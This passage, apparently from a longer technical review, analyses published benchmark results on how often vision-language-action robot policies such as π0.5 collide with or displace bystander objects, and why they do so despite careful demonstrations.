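Fan and colleagues caution that SI doesn't prove a violation is unavoidable, because it covers only the policies they tested. None of these policies was trained with a penalty for contact force or for displacing bystander objects, so they could all be committing the same avoidable violations. A policy trained with such a penalty might complete the task without a violation. The high SI values could also mean that a safety rule is too strict for the task.

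An SI of zero isn't conclusive either. Suppose 18 policies each succeed 20 times on a task, with a 10% chance of breaking a rule in each success. The chance that at least one policy has no violations is about 90%, so SI would usually be zero even though every policy regularly breaks a rule. A low SI is good evidence that success without violations is possible, but not that it is typical.

SI also combines every type of violation. Four tasks have SI values above 50%. The rule about bystander objects is switched off for two of them, turning on a microwave and a LIBERO task that involves turning a knob, so displaced bystanders can't explain their high values. The other two are pick-and-place tasks in RoboCasa-365, where bystander displacement made up only 2% to 6% of the violations in each policy's unsafe successes and is unlikely to be the main cause. The four tasks therefore provide almost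 no evidence that robots have to push bystander objects aside.

Repeating a task from the same starting arrangement gives more direct evidence. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model, eight times from each of 200 starting arrangements in one group of LIBERO tasks. Of its 1,577 successes, 202 broke a safety rule, almost always by moving a bystander object more than 5 mm. In 170 of those 202, the policy also succeeded safely in another run from the same arrangement, so the arrangement hadn't forced the violation.

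The pattern was especially clear when the robot had to pick up a bowl from a small dish. Of the 20 starting arrangements for this task, 19 produced both safe and unsafe successes. When the bowl stood next to a box of cookies, three arrangements produced only unsafe successes. The box may have left too little room for the gripper in those three, but eight attempts are too few to rule out a clean grasp.

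## How often do current vision-language-action models disturb other objects?

The rate depends mostly on what stands near the arm and on what counts as a disturbance. In sparse tabletop scenes, vision-language-action models push a bystander object 5 mm or more in about one episode in ten. When obstacles are in the arm's path, the models noticeably move or turn at least one obstacle in 27% to 37% of episodes. If any contact counts, a widely used model collides in 83% of episodes. If only toppled objects, dropped objects and spills count, the rate in one crowded tableware test was zero. All these figures come from simulation, because tests on real robots are still too small to give a precise rate.

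### Sparse tables and ordinary kitchens

The largest set of measurements comes from Fan and colleagues, who ran 18 existing policies on LIBERO scenes designed to test skill, not safety. They gave each policy 20 attempts at each of 40 tasks (four suites of ten), for a total of 14,400 episodes. Their bystander rule, which requires every surrounding object to stay within 5 mm of its starting place, applied to 34 of the tasks. The policies broke it in 9.7% of the episodes on those 34 tasks.

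In the Spatial suite, the robot picks up a bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. In the Object suite, it puts a grocery item in a basket. The Goal suite keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. The averages below are calculated from the published rates for each policy.

| LIBERO suite | Average over 18 policies | Lowest policy | Highest policy |
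|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 12.8% | 7.0% | 25.5% |
| Object | 3.0% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Goal | 10.4% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Long | 6.7% | 2.0% | 10.5% |

These rates are shares of all episodes, including those from the six tasks without the bystander rule. Those tasks belong to the Goal and Long suites, so the rates for those two suites are somewhat too low.

The layout of the table can matter more than the choice of policy. For example, π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, moved a bystander object in 1.0% of episodes in the Object suite and 23.5% in the Spatial suite. Some Spatial tasks start with the bowl on a small dish or right beside a box of cookies, which leaves the gripper little room. These rates are imprecise because each comes from 200 episodes. The 1.0% rate represents two episodes, and the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

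Fan and colleagues also tested nine policies on 18 tasks in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365, with 50 episodes per task. The bystander rule applied to only six of the tasks, and the policies broke it in 4.7% of the episodes for those six. Individual policies' rates ranged from about 2% to 6%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, from July 2026, is one of the newest policies with a published rate, and its developers trained it on more than 100,000 hours of real robot data. It moved a bystander object in just under 5% of the episodes in which the rule applied, close to the average for the nine.

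The benchmark's better-known figures are much higher because they combine up to eight kinds of violation. About half of all RoboCasa-365 episodes had at least one violation, but mostly from excessive force or tilting a carried object. The contact force exceeded 200 newtons in 40% of episodes. The arm hit or pressed on furniture with more than 200 newtons in 36% of the episodes that had a rule about the arm and furniture. Treating the share of unsafe episodes as the rate of disturbed objects would overstate that rate roughly tenfold.

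### Obstacles in the arm's path

In LIBERO, an arm can often take its usual route without hitting anything. Li and colleagues built RoboPRO to remove that advantage. It has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four furnished rooms: an office, a study, a small kitchen and a large kitchen with a refrigerator and deep cabinets. Each task has a clean version, which contains only the furniture and the objects the task needs, and a cluttered version with 6 to 15 added obstacles.

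The software finds the space the arm passes through in a standard demonstration of the task and places the obstacles inside it, at least 5 cm apart. About 70% are tall, such as bottles, plant pots and trophies, and the rest are short, such as staplers and tissue boxes. A robot that repeats the standard movement will hit something, so it has to find another route.

Li and colleagues tested three policies, each in 1,600 clean and 1,600 cluttered episodes. They counted object collisions and furniture collisions separately, with the limits described earlier. The table's last two columns give the share of successful episodes with either kind of collision, calculated from the published success rates.

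| Policy | Object collision, clean | Object collision, cluttered | Furniture collision, clean | Furniture collision, cluttered | Successes with a collision, clean | Successes with a collision, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3% | 35% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 30% |
| π0 | 3% | 37% | 12% | 12% | 7% | 30% |
| π0.5 | 3% | 27% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 21% |

Almost all of the increase from clean to cluttered scenes comes from the policies moving objects. In the clean scenes, the policies collided with furniture more often than they moved objects, and the few objects they moved were also part of the task. In the cluttered scenes, they moved objects three to six times as often as they collided with furniture.

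Li and colleagues show examples such as a robot knocking down an orange bottle while carrying something else, and one putting an apple on top of a bystander object instead of on the table. The apple example is easy to overlook as a disturbance because the arm may never touch the object underneath.

Collisions were more common in failed episodes than in successful ones. In the cluttered scenes, π0.5 had a collision in about half of its failures and a fifth of its successes, compared with about 58% and 30% for π0. For all their rules combined, Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones.

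In cluttered scenes, collisions were most common in the large kitchen, where they occurred in 40% to 49% of successes, depending on the policy, compared with 11% to 26% in the other three rooms. In the kitchen's clean scenes, the share was only 9% to 12%, so the furniture alone doesn't explain the high rate. The refrigerator and deep cabinets probably leave the arm fewer ways around an obstacle than an open desk does.

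Longer tasks also had more collisions. RoboPRO has 60 tasks that need a single skill, such as picking an apple out of a sink, and 20 that chain two to four skills, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out and closing it again. With clean and cluttered scenes combined, π0.5 had a collision in 19% of episodes for the single-skill tasks and 32% for the chained ones. All of the increase came from failed episodes, since about 9% of episodes succeeded despite a collision in both kinds of task. But fewer episodes of the chained tasks succeeded, so roughly 18% of their successes included a collision, compared with 13% for the single-skill tasks.

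Li and colleagues also changed the lighting, the look of the furniture and the wording of the instructions in 12 of the tasks. Indirect or wordy instructions raised the collision rate by 1 to 5 percentage points, probably because the robot sometimes reached for the wrong object. Clutter raised the rate by 20 to 30 points.

### How many objects it takes

In Li and colleagues' results for π0.5 and X-VLA, most of the extra collisions appear with the first six obstacles. From clean scenes to scenes with six obstacles, the total collision rate roughly tripled for both policies, and the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision fell by 16 and 21 percentage points. From 6 to 15 obstacles, the collision rate rose only slightly, to 37% for π0.5 and 38% for X-VLA.

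This is a much flatter curve than one would expect if each obstacle added the same independent risk. Suppose that a robot hits at least one of six obstacles in a quarter of episodes. With fifteen obstacles, it would then hit at least one in about half:

1 − 0.75^(15/6) ≈ 0.51

The observed rates are well below that, even though they include collisions with furniture, possibly because collisions are concentrated in certain tasks and layouts where the policy takes a bad route and hits something regardless of how many obstacles there are. Two separately trained policies show this pattern, so Li and colleagues attribute it to how the benchmark places clutter.

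The collision rate also levels off because RoboPRO counts an episode once, whether the robot moves one bottle or sweeps five off the counter. The number of disturbed objects, or the distance they travel, could keep rising after the collision rate has levelled off. In the scenes of Zheng and colleagues described in the previous section, where contact was often necessary, the average displacement kept rising as the number of objects increased from 8 to 12.

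The curve has no points between zero and six obstacles, so it doesn't show whether a single bottle in the path would cause most of the increase. With only 160 episodes per policy at each point, the uncertainty is about seven percentage points either way, so the small rise after six obstacles could be partly chance.

### Counting every contact

Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that π0.5 often collides even in scenes with few obstacles. It collided in 82.9% of the 1,600 episodes in SafeLIBERO, their version of LIBERO with added obstacles. Li and colleagues describe SafeLIBERO's clutter as sparse, with too few objects to affect the arm's route much.

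Across the four suites, π0.5 avoided collisions in 14% to 20% of episodes. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, avoided them in an average of 11.3% of episodes, based on the paper's results for each suite, although the paper prints the average as 5.7%.

The published rates imply that at least 70% of π0.5's successes involved a collision. π0.5 completed the task in 57.8% of episodes, but only 17.1% of episodes were collision-free. Even if all of those were successes, the remaining 40.7 percentage points of successes involved a collision. The same calculation gives at least 57% for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 26.2% of episodes.

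A collision here may not have disturbed the obstacle, and Hu and colleagues don't report how far the obstacles moved. But they found that the models often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target from view.

A low collision rate is possible even with obstacles on the table. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several vision-language-action models on a suite called Tabletop Spatial Avoidance. Its 15 tasks have three levels of difficulty: familiar obstacles that stand still, obstacles that move, and obstacles of unfamiliar shapes. The models attempted each task ten times with each of three random seeds.

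At the easiest level, π0.5 collided in 2.7% of episodes. Unfamiliar objects raised the rate to 3.3%, and changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position raised it to 4.7%. Moving the objects to new places had the largest effect, raising it to 6.3%. In a different suite, where the robot had to avoid a human hand holding an unfamiliar object, the rate was 10%. A conventional planner with exact information about the scene completed 87% of episodes in that suite and never collided, so a clear path existed in at least the episodes it completed.

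Two features of the test help explain the low rates. Cui and colleagues had trained the models on demonstrations from similar scenes, in which a motion planner steered the robot around the obstacles. A collision also ended the episode immediately and counted as a failure, so a robot could collide at most once per episode.

Many episodes without a collision still failed. At the easiest level, π0.5 succeeded in 58% of episodes and failed without a collision in about 39%. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped or wavered near obstacles until time ran out, and others that cleanly picked up the wrong object. A robot that hesitates on the way to a crowded part of the table has fewer chances to knock something over there.

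### Household chores

In household chores, the robot also has to drive, handle doors and use tools, and it could disturb something at any point over several minutes. Rasouli and colleagues reran the two best policies from the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, RLC and Comet, both built on π0.5. They chose 20 chores of moderate difficulty that involve support objects, such as a chopping board or a table, with ten versions of each. As in their seQ score, they counted a fall, a shift of more than 10 cm or another hazard as a violation.

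RLC averaged 0.35 such violations per attempt and Comet 0.31. These are counts, not shares of episodes, because a robot can disturb several support objects in one attempt. The counts vary widely across chores.

| Chore | RLC, violations per attempt | Comet, violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting vegetables | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Cooking cabbage | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Canning food | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Chopping an onion | 0.8 | 0.8 |
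| Cleaning up a desk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Preparing a lunch box | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Setting up a coffee station | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cleaning up plates and food | 0.1 | 0 |
| The other 12 chores | 0 | 0 |

The average violation counts in the table set an upper limit on the share of attempts with a violation. In the three chores that average more than one violation per attempt, every attempt could have included one. In the other chores, the share can't be higher than the average count. Over all 20 chores, at most about 27% of RLC's attempts and 24% of Comet's included a violation. The true shares are lower if some attempts at the other chores had more than one.

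In one typical case, the RLC policy sometimes dropped the chopping board on the floor while trying to cook cabbage, although it never met any of the chore's sub-goals. Cooking cabbage and chopping an onion are among the chores with the most violations.

These averages probably understate what a more successful robot would disturb. On average, RLC met about 26% of a chore's sub-goals and Comet 19%. Many attempts stalled early because the robot couldn't grasp an object or drive to the right place, and Rasouli and colleagues point out that a robot that makes no progress has little opportunity to cause a violation.

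Eight robotics experts watched 500 video recordings of RLC, ten for each of the challenge's 50 chores, and noted what went wrong. Failed grasps affected the most chores, but collisions were also common. In these collisions, the robot almost always hit something it wasn't handling at the time, such as furniture or a container. Rasouli and colleagues found the collisions notable because the challenge's scenes are mostly uncluttered.

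### Counting only falls and spills

The lowest rate is zero, on 55 tasks in Peng and colleagues' ManiGuard in which the robot has to fetch an object from among densely packed tableware. No policy broke the rules, which forbid toppling or dropping the target or anything around it and, in the 26 tasks where the robot carries a filled container, spilling the contents.

Some policies avoided violations by doing very little. For the models without task-specific training, between half and four fifths of the apparently safe episodes across all of ManiGuard's tasks were ones in which the robot never touched a relevant object. But that can't explain the whole result on the crowded tableware tasks, because the best fine-tuned policy completed them safely in 81% of episodes. Each policy attempted the basic form of these tasks 165 times, and zero violations in that many attempts is consistent with a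 true violation rate of up to about 2%.

The rules allow any amount of sliding. A robot could push a bowl 8 cm across the table and still pass, but it would fail under the displacement limits of LIBERO and RoboPRO. Plates and bowls are low and wide, so they probably slide more easily than they topple. The zero result means that these policies rarely knock over tableware, but they may still slide it out of place.

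Across all of ManiGuard's tasks, the fine-tuned models broke a rule in 17.5% to 37.3% of episodes. These figures aren't disturbance rates, because the rules also cover mistakes with the target itself, such as lifting a jar before closing it.

### Benchmarks that combine disturbance with other hazards

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps to existing simulated tasks, creating 66 scenarios. Its software monitors whether the robot moves a distractor too far, but the published results combine this with violations involving excessive force, heat, insufficient distance between two arms and steps in the wrong order. The robot can also break a rule without touching anything, by passing too close to an obstacle.

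In the main results, the safest of the four policies, OpenVLA-OFT, broke a rule in 21% of episodes, including 6% in which it completed the task. The least safe, a smaller imitation-learning policy called ACT, broke a rule in 49%, including 12% in which it completed the task. If the published totals include the distractor check, they are upper limits on how often each policy moved a distractor too far, and the true rates could be much lower.

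Fan and colleagues report that VLA-Arena, a set of 170 tasks with five suites devoted to safety, adds up violations along the robot's path into a score. A score of this kind reflects both how often violations happen and how long they last, so it doesn't give the share of episodes in which an object moved. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists among VLA-Arena's main findings that current models don't take enough account of safety constraints, but it gives no disturbance rate.

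SafeManip applies yes-or-no safety rules to the RoboCasa-365 kitchen tasks. Fan and colleagues list it as having no published thresholds in their comparison of benchmarks. Readers can't compare SafeManip's results with the rates above without knowing how far an object must move to break a rule.

### Why the rates run from zero to over 80%

Several of these teams tested versions of π0.5, so its results show how much the rate depends on the test. The table lists these results from lowest to highest. The LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 rates cover only the episodes in which the bystander rule applied.

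| Test | Surroundings | What counts | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiGuard, crowded tableware | Dense tableware around the target | Toppling, dropping or spilling | 0% |
| RoboCasa-365 | Ordinary kitchen scenes | Moving a bystander by 5 mm | About 3% |
| LIBERO-Safety, easiest tabletop level | Familiar obstacles that stand still | A collision, which ends the episode | 2.7% |
| RoboPRO, clean | Only the objects the task needs | Moving an object by 1 cm or turning it by 0.1 radians | 3% |
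| LIBERO | A few objects on a table | Moving a bystander by 5 mm | About 12% |
| RoboPRO, cluttered | 6 to 15 obstacles in the arm's path | Moving an object by 1 cm or turning it by 0.1 radians | 27% |
| SafeLIBERO | Obstacles near the target or in the path | Any contact | 83% |

RoboPRO provides the clearest evidence for the effect of obstacle placement. It keeps the policy, tasks and limits the same and changes only the obstacles, which raises the disturbance rate for π0.5 from 3% to 27%. A crowded scene can also be easier than a sparse one, because ten objects at the back of a table matter less than one bottle between the gripper and the target.

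On LIBERO, the measured disturbance rate depends heavily on the displacement limit. When Fan and colleagues rescored their episodes, at least three quarters of the displacements flagged at 5 mm were smaller than 50 mm. Pushes of 50 mm or more, which are closer to what most people would call knocking things about, therefore occurred in at most about 2% of all episodes.

Counting any contact raises the rate further, but by an unknown amount. SafeLIBERO differs from LIBERO in both its obstacles and what it counts, so the increase from about 12% to 83% combines the two effects. Scoring the SafeLIBERO episodes by displacement as well would separate them.

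The versions of π0.5 also differed in their training data. The version in SafeLIBERO was trained on ordinary LIBERO scenes, where little is in the arm's way, so it hadn't learned to go around obstacles. The version in LIBERO-Safety was trained on thousands of demonstrations that did go around obstacles, which probably explains much of the gap between 83% and 2.7%. But the version in RoboPRO was trained on 8,000 cluttered demonstrations in which a planner avoided every obstacle, and it still moved an object in more than a quarter of the cluttered test scenes.

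## Why do policies trained on careful demonstrations still hit things?

A policy that copied careful demonstrations perfectly would be careful too. Rasouli and colleagues note that violations are rare in the demonstrations for the BEHAVIOR-1K chores but common when the trained policies run. They don't count the violations in the demonstrations, so we don't know how much more often the policies commit them.

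Some demonstrations are less careful than they look. Some recordings in experiments by Balaji and colleagues showed damage, and policies became safer once the team removed those recordings. But copying bad examples can't explain the collisions in RoboPRO, where the demonstrations avoided every obstacle.

Experiments show that policies do far worse in clutter if their demonstrations included no clutter. The evidence is less direct for the other explanations: drift after a mistake, confusion about the target, and a limited view of the arm.

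### Demonstrations without obstacles

On a clear table the demonstrator can take the direct route, so the recording doesn't show what to do when a bottle is in the way. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes two policies trained without obstacles. On a clear table, each policy picked up an object and placed it elsewhere in 20 of 20 attempts, but they did not reliably avoid obstacles that the researchers added later.

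Li and colleagues tested this explanation by training π0.5 on four sets of RoboPRO demonstrations. They ran each version on 12 medium-difficulty tasks, three from each room. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training demonstrations | Success, clean scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without collision, cluttered | Cluttered successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
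| 8,000 clean | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% | 34% |
| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% | 31% |
| 4,000 of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% | 28% |
| 8,000 of each | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% | 34% |

The first two versions were trained on the same number of demonstrations, so the difference between them comes from what the demonstrations contained. Training on cluttered demonstrations more than doubled both the success rate in clutter and the rate of success without a collision.

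The cluttered demonstrations had little effect on how often the policy hit something when it succeeded. Collisions occurred in 34% of successes for the version trained on clean scenes and 31% for the version trained on cluttered ones. These rates correspond to 19 of 57 and 41 of 133 successes, which is too few to tell the two rates apart. The cluttered demonstrations clearly helped the policy finish tasks in clutter, but these results don't show that they reduced collisions in the tasks it finished. The policy may have collided less often when it failed, but Li and colleagues don't give the overall collision rates for the four versions.

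Unlike the clean demonstrations, the cluttered ones show both the robot going around obstacles and the target among other objects. A policy trained only on clear tables may fail in clutter because the camera images are unfamiliar, even where the direct route is open. Training another version on scenes with the extra objects at the back of the table, out of the arm's way, would separate the effect of seeing clutter from the effect of seeing the robot avoid it.

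Training on more demonstrations of the same kind didn't help much, as the version with all 16,000 did no better in clutter than the version with half as many. Li and colleagues suggest that demonstrations in clean and cluttered scenes conflict, since the clean ones show direct movements and the cluttered ones show detours. The version trained only on clutter had the highest rate of collision-free success, but its lead over the mixed versions is small enough to be due to chance.

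In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 42 demonstrations for each of four skills, with only the task's objects on the table. They then trained a second version with an additional 45 demonstrations per skill that included distractors. They tested the policy in 216 scenes with 0 to 16 distractors and counted any contact with a distractor as a collision.

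The extra demonstrations raised the success rate from 47% to 65% and lowered the collision rate from 38% to 27%. Part of the improvement may come from the amount of training data alone, because the second version had about twice as many demonstrations.

As in RoboPRO, the share of successes that involved a collision hardly fell. The published rates imply that it was 30% for the first version and 26% for the second. The improvement came from trials that failed with a collision, which fell from about 24% of all trials to 10%, partly because the robot failed less often and partly because it hit things in a smaller share of its failures.

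### Drift after a mistake

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well. If the gripper misses its grasp by two centimetres, the next camera image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the policy's next movement may be worse. Each error takes the robot further from the situations the demonstrations cover, which researchers call drift from the training distribution.

The longer a policy runs, the more likely it is to drift away from the situations in its demonstrations. If it has a 1% chance of drifting at each step and never returns, it will have drifted in 63% of episodes after 100 steps and in 87% after 200. A detour it learned for one arrangement of objects may then be useless, because the arm no longer starts the detour from the right place.

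Li and colleagues use drift to explain why π0.5 collided more in tasks that chain several skills. All of the increase came from failed episodes. Episodes that failed and included a collision made up 10% of all episodes in single-skill tasks and 23% in chained ones.

About half of that increase comes from there being more failures. The published averages imply that π0.5 failed in roughly 29% of single-skill episodes and 50% of chained ones. It collided in about 34% of the single-skill failures. At the same rate, about 17% of chained episodes would have ended in failure and included a collision. The actual figure was six percentage points higher because failures in chained tasks were more likely to include a collision. Drift could cause this, but so could the longer time the arm spends near obstacles. Li and colleagues didn't measure how far the robot had strayed from the demonstrated situations,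 so drift is their untested interpretation.

Fan and colleagues found the same association across 18,000 episodes, with violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes, but these rates combine two very different benchmarks. On LIBERO, the averages for each policy imply violations in about 57% of failures and 19% of successes. In the RoboCasa-365 kitchens, the figures are about 57% and 46%, so successful episodes there broke a rule almost as often as failed ones.

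Many of these violations don't involve bystander objects. In about a quarter of the LIBERO failures, the arm touched itself, which almost never happened in a success. Fan and colleagues' breakdown by rule implies that the robot displaced a bystander in roughly 15% of LIBERO failures and 8% of successes. Displacement is therefore also associated with failure, but less strongly than violations overall. The association also differs between policies. SmolVLA displaced bystanders in about 21% of its failures and 6% of its successes, while OpenVLA did so in about 6% of its failures and 7% of its successes.

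These percentages don't show whether the collision or the failure came first. A robot may fumble a grasp and then hit something, as the drift explanation predicts. It may also fail because it hit something first, such as a bottle that it knocked in front of the target. A cramped layout could cause both the collision and the failure. Failed episodes also tend to last longer, since many run until the time limit, which leaves more time for collisions.

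Experimental evidence indicates that collisions can cause failures. In *EmbodiSteer*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained policies on demonstrations without obstacles and ran them on two real robot arms. The policies succeeded in 49 of 60 trials on clear tables. With obstacles added, they succeeded in 25 of 60 and collided in 58. The team then added software that steered the whole arm away from obstacles, without changing the policies. Collisions fell to 4 of 60 trials and successes rose to 47. This restored nearly all the lost successes, so in these scenes the collisions, or the blocked routes that led to them, were causing most of the extra failures.

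The same project also offers some support for drift. The steering software pushes the arm off the path the policy would have taken, which creates unfamiliar situations. In a simulated coffee-making task, Wang and colleagues retrained the policy with between 20 and 200 demonstrations, and separately varied how much the demonstrated paths differed. More demonstrations and more varied ones both raised the success rate under steering. Wider coverage seems to help a policy carry on after something has displaced it, although the comparison measured task success, not collisions.

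Drift can also leave a robot stuck without a collision. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) describes an episode in which a correction to the robot's movement avoided an obstacle but left the robot in an unfamiliar position. The robot then made no progress and ran out of time.

Very small differences can also change the outcome. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the winning BEHAVIOR-1K policy with its published weights and random seeds, its scores on three chores differed from the official ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that slight changes in lighting and shadows between runs caused the difference. When Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 repeatedly from the same starting arrangement, it often displaced a bystander object in one run and not in another. Both results are consistent with small errors sometimes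 growing, but neither team traced how an individual error developed.

### Reaching for the wrong object

A robot that picks up the wrong object disturbs something it should have left alone, even if it handles the object gently. Its path to that object may also cross a part of the table that the correct path would have avoided.

In the simulated part of *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli and colleagues generated 6,000 scenes by adding 1 to 12 household objects to standard tabletop tasks. They kept at least half of the target visible and left space around it, so the robot could reach it without rearranging anything. The three policies they tested on all the tasks still touched an added object in 68% to 87% of scenes.

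When the policy failed, the robot had often grasped the wrong object. In one scene it took a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and in another a blue, box-shaped tin of meat instead of a green can of soft drink. The real arm made the same mistake, sometimes with only one distractor on the table.

Going for the wrong object probably doesn't cause most of the contact, though. For episodes where the gripper never reached the target, the team measured how close it came. For π0 the distance was sometimes more than half a metre, which suggests that the robot was heading for something else. The policy CogACT usually got much closer to the target, but it touched distractors in 87% of scenes, compared with 84% for π0. If going for the wrong object were the main cause of contact, CogACT should have touched distractors in fewer scenes than π0.

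Some models seem to hardly use the name of the requested object. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test with a single object on the table and an instruction that asks for a different one, so the right response is to pick up nothing. Over 20 attempts for each pairing of requested and visible object, the models tended to grasp whatever was there. The paper attributes this to training on movements alone, which it says gradually weakens the link between words and images that the model learned earlier. The test shows the behaviour but doesn't establish that cause.

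In longer chores, a robot can confuse whole tasks. Experts who reviewed the BEHAVIOR-1K recordings saw a robot put a chicken on a shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge.

Li and colleagues tested whether wording confuses policies by changing only the instruction. For each RoboPRO task, they wrote 50 harder instructions, ten of each of five kinds: those that added irrelevant background, mentioned other objects in the scene, described the target indirectly, required a step of reasoning, or were chatty or polite. An instruction to put the apple on the plate might become a request to look at both fruits, move the red one, and leave the banana where it is.

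The new wording raised the collision rate slightly and lowered the success rate by 6 to 8 percentage points across three policies. For π0.5, the share of episodes that failed with a collision rose from about 14% to 24%, while the share that succeeded despite one fell from about 10% to 5%. One would expect this if the robot sometimes moved toward the wrong object and hit things on the way.

Since only the wording changed, the experiment shows that instructions can affect collisions. But Li and colleagues didn't count how often the robot reached for the wrong object, so we can only infer that this caused the extra collisions. Changing the objects' appearance or identity also raised the collision rate, by 5 points for π0 and 3 points for π0.5, but barely changed the success rate. Collisions can therefore increase without any sign that the policy has lost track of its task.

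### Parts of the arm outside the policy's view

A robot's elbow can knock a vase off the shelf even when its gripper follows a safe path. Many policies output only where the gripper should go, and separate software works out the joint angles. Wang and colleagues note that this format is popular because a gripper position means the same thing on every arm, so researchers can combine recordings from different robots.

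The policies in EmbodiSteer are an extreme case. For the real-robot tests, people recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, so there was no robot arm in the training data. In simulation, EmbodiSteer used a floating gripper and recorded images only from a wrist camera, which doesn't show the elbow.

Wang and colleagues ran the simulated policies on nine arms. Adding obstacles reduced the success rate from 90% to 36%, with collisions in 58% of episodes. The steering software, which has a model of the arm and the positions of the obstacles, raised success to 64% and cut collisions to 12%.

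The software tries to keep the gripper close to the policy's intended path while moving the rest of the arm out of the way. Its success suggests that the gripper's path was often usable and that the problem was the position of the arm behind it. But the collision rates cover the whole robot, so they don't show how often the elbow or forearm made contact. The demonstrations also contained no obstacles, so the policy had neither information about its arm nor examples of detours, and either gap could have caused collisions. Adding obstacles to the hand-held demonstrations and counting contacts for each part of the arm would help separate the two causes.

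After watching their reinforcement learning agents fail, Ni and colleagues similarly blamed the fixed camera, along with the arm's limited freedom of movement. Letting the agents tilt the camera and rotate the wrist improved their performance, but agents trained with the disturbance penalty benefited mainly by completing the task more often. Limited view and movement may therefore explain only part of the disturbance.

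Fan and colleagues measured contact forces separately for the robot and the object it carries. In the RoboCasa-365 kitchens, the carried object pressed on furniture with more than 200 newtons in only 1% of the episodes where the rule for carried objects applied, compared with 36% for the arm or gripper. Hard contact with furniture therefore comes overwhelmingly from the robot. This is only weak evidence that the policy fails to account for where the arm is, because the measurement doesn't distinguish the gripper from the elbow, and much of the contact may happen while the gripper is reaching for something. The measurement also covers only furniture, and the part of the robot that most often moves a cup could be different.

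Speed may also matter. An arm that moves twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy when it hits something, and it covers more distance before the policy can respond to a new image. Fan and colleagues defined a check for gripper speeds above 1 metre per second but left it out of their safety scores because judging the risk would also require information such as the payload and stopping distance. The RoboPRO and *Distracted Robot* comparisons changed the scenes, instructions or training data, but not speed. A direct test would run the same policy from the same starting arrangements at several speeds and compare how far the bystander objects moved.

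## Do more capable policies disturb less or more?

Policies that succeed more often tend to disturb something in slightly fewer episodes, partly because they fail less and failed attempts cause more disturbance. It is not clear that their successful attempts cause less. If the share of successes with a disturbance stays the same, a policy that succeeds more often also produces more successes in which it pushed or knocked something. The evidence is fairly weak because the policies compared differ in many ways besides capability.

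Success rate is the only measure of capability that nearly all the tests share, but it's crude because it leaves out how fast a robot works, how many kinds of task it can do and how it copes with unfamiliar scenes. Which policy succeeds more often also depends on the test. In tests by Fan and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning, succeeded slightly more often than π0.5 on the ordinary LIBERO tasks (97.8% to 96.6%). When Hu and colleagues added obstacles to LIBERO scenes, π0.5 succeeded more than twice as often as OpenVLA-OFT. Their order for disturbance changed too. OpenVLA-OFT displaced bystander objects less often on the ordinary tasks, but it had fewer collision-free episodes once there were obstacles. The two teams may have used differently trained versions of the policies, but neither policy was more capable in both sets of tests.

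### Four quantities that can move apart

Let s be the success rate, q the disturbed share of successes, and f the share of failures in which the robot disturbed something. Then

disturbance per episode = s·q + (1 − s)·f

disturbed successes per episode = s·q

A more capable policy can disturb objects in fewer episodes just because it fails less often. Suppose one policy succeeds in 50 of 100 episodes and another in 90, and both disturb something in 20% of their successes and 50% of their failures. The weaker policy disturbs something in 35 episodes and the stronger one in 23. The stronger policy still has more successes in which something is disturbed, 18 compared with 10, because it succeeds more often.

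None of these three numbers measures severity, which is how far an object moves or how badly it is damaged. A policy could disturb objects less often but do more damage when it does.

The effect of failures is smaller in real data but still matters. On LIBERO, the robots displaced a bystander object in roughly 8% of successes and 15% of failures. If success rose from 70% to 98% and those two rates stayed fixed, the share of episodes with a disturbance would fall from about 10% to 8%, even though the policy had become no more careful in either successes or failures. Disturbed successes would rise from 5.6 to 7.8 per 100 episodes.

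### The best policy in cluttered rooms

RoboPRO provides the best evidence that more capable policies disturb less. In its cluttered scenes, π0.5 had both the highest success rate and the lowest collision rate. Pressing on furniture also counts as a collision. The last two columns are calculated from the rates Li and colleagues published.

| Policy | Success | Episodes with a collision | Successes with a collision, per 100 episodes | Share of successes with a collision |
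|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 40% | 39% | 12 | 30% |
| π0 | 47% | 45% | 14 | 30% |
| π0.5 | 61% | 32% | 13 | 21% |

Li and colleagues conclude that competence and collision avoidance are not in tension. That is a fair reading of the π0.5 results, but three policies are too few to establish a trend, and the other two show the opposite pattern, with π0 both succeeding and colliding more often than X-VLA. All three had almost the same number of successes with a collision, so π0.5's additional successes were collision-free.

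Part of π0.5's advantage over X-VLA comes from where each policy succeeded. Collisions were far more common in the large kitchen than in the other three rooms. About 41% of X-VLA's successes in clutter came from that kitchen, compared with 27% for π0.5, which also did well in the other rooms. If each room counts equally, the share of successes with a collision is about 25% for X-VLA, 28% for π0 and 21% for π0.5, and the gap between X-VLA and π0.5 shrinks from nine percentage points to about four.

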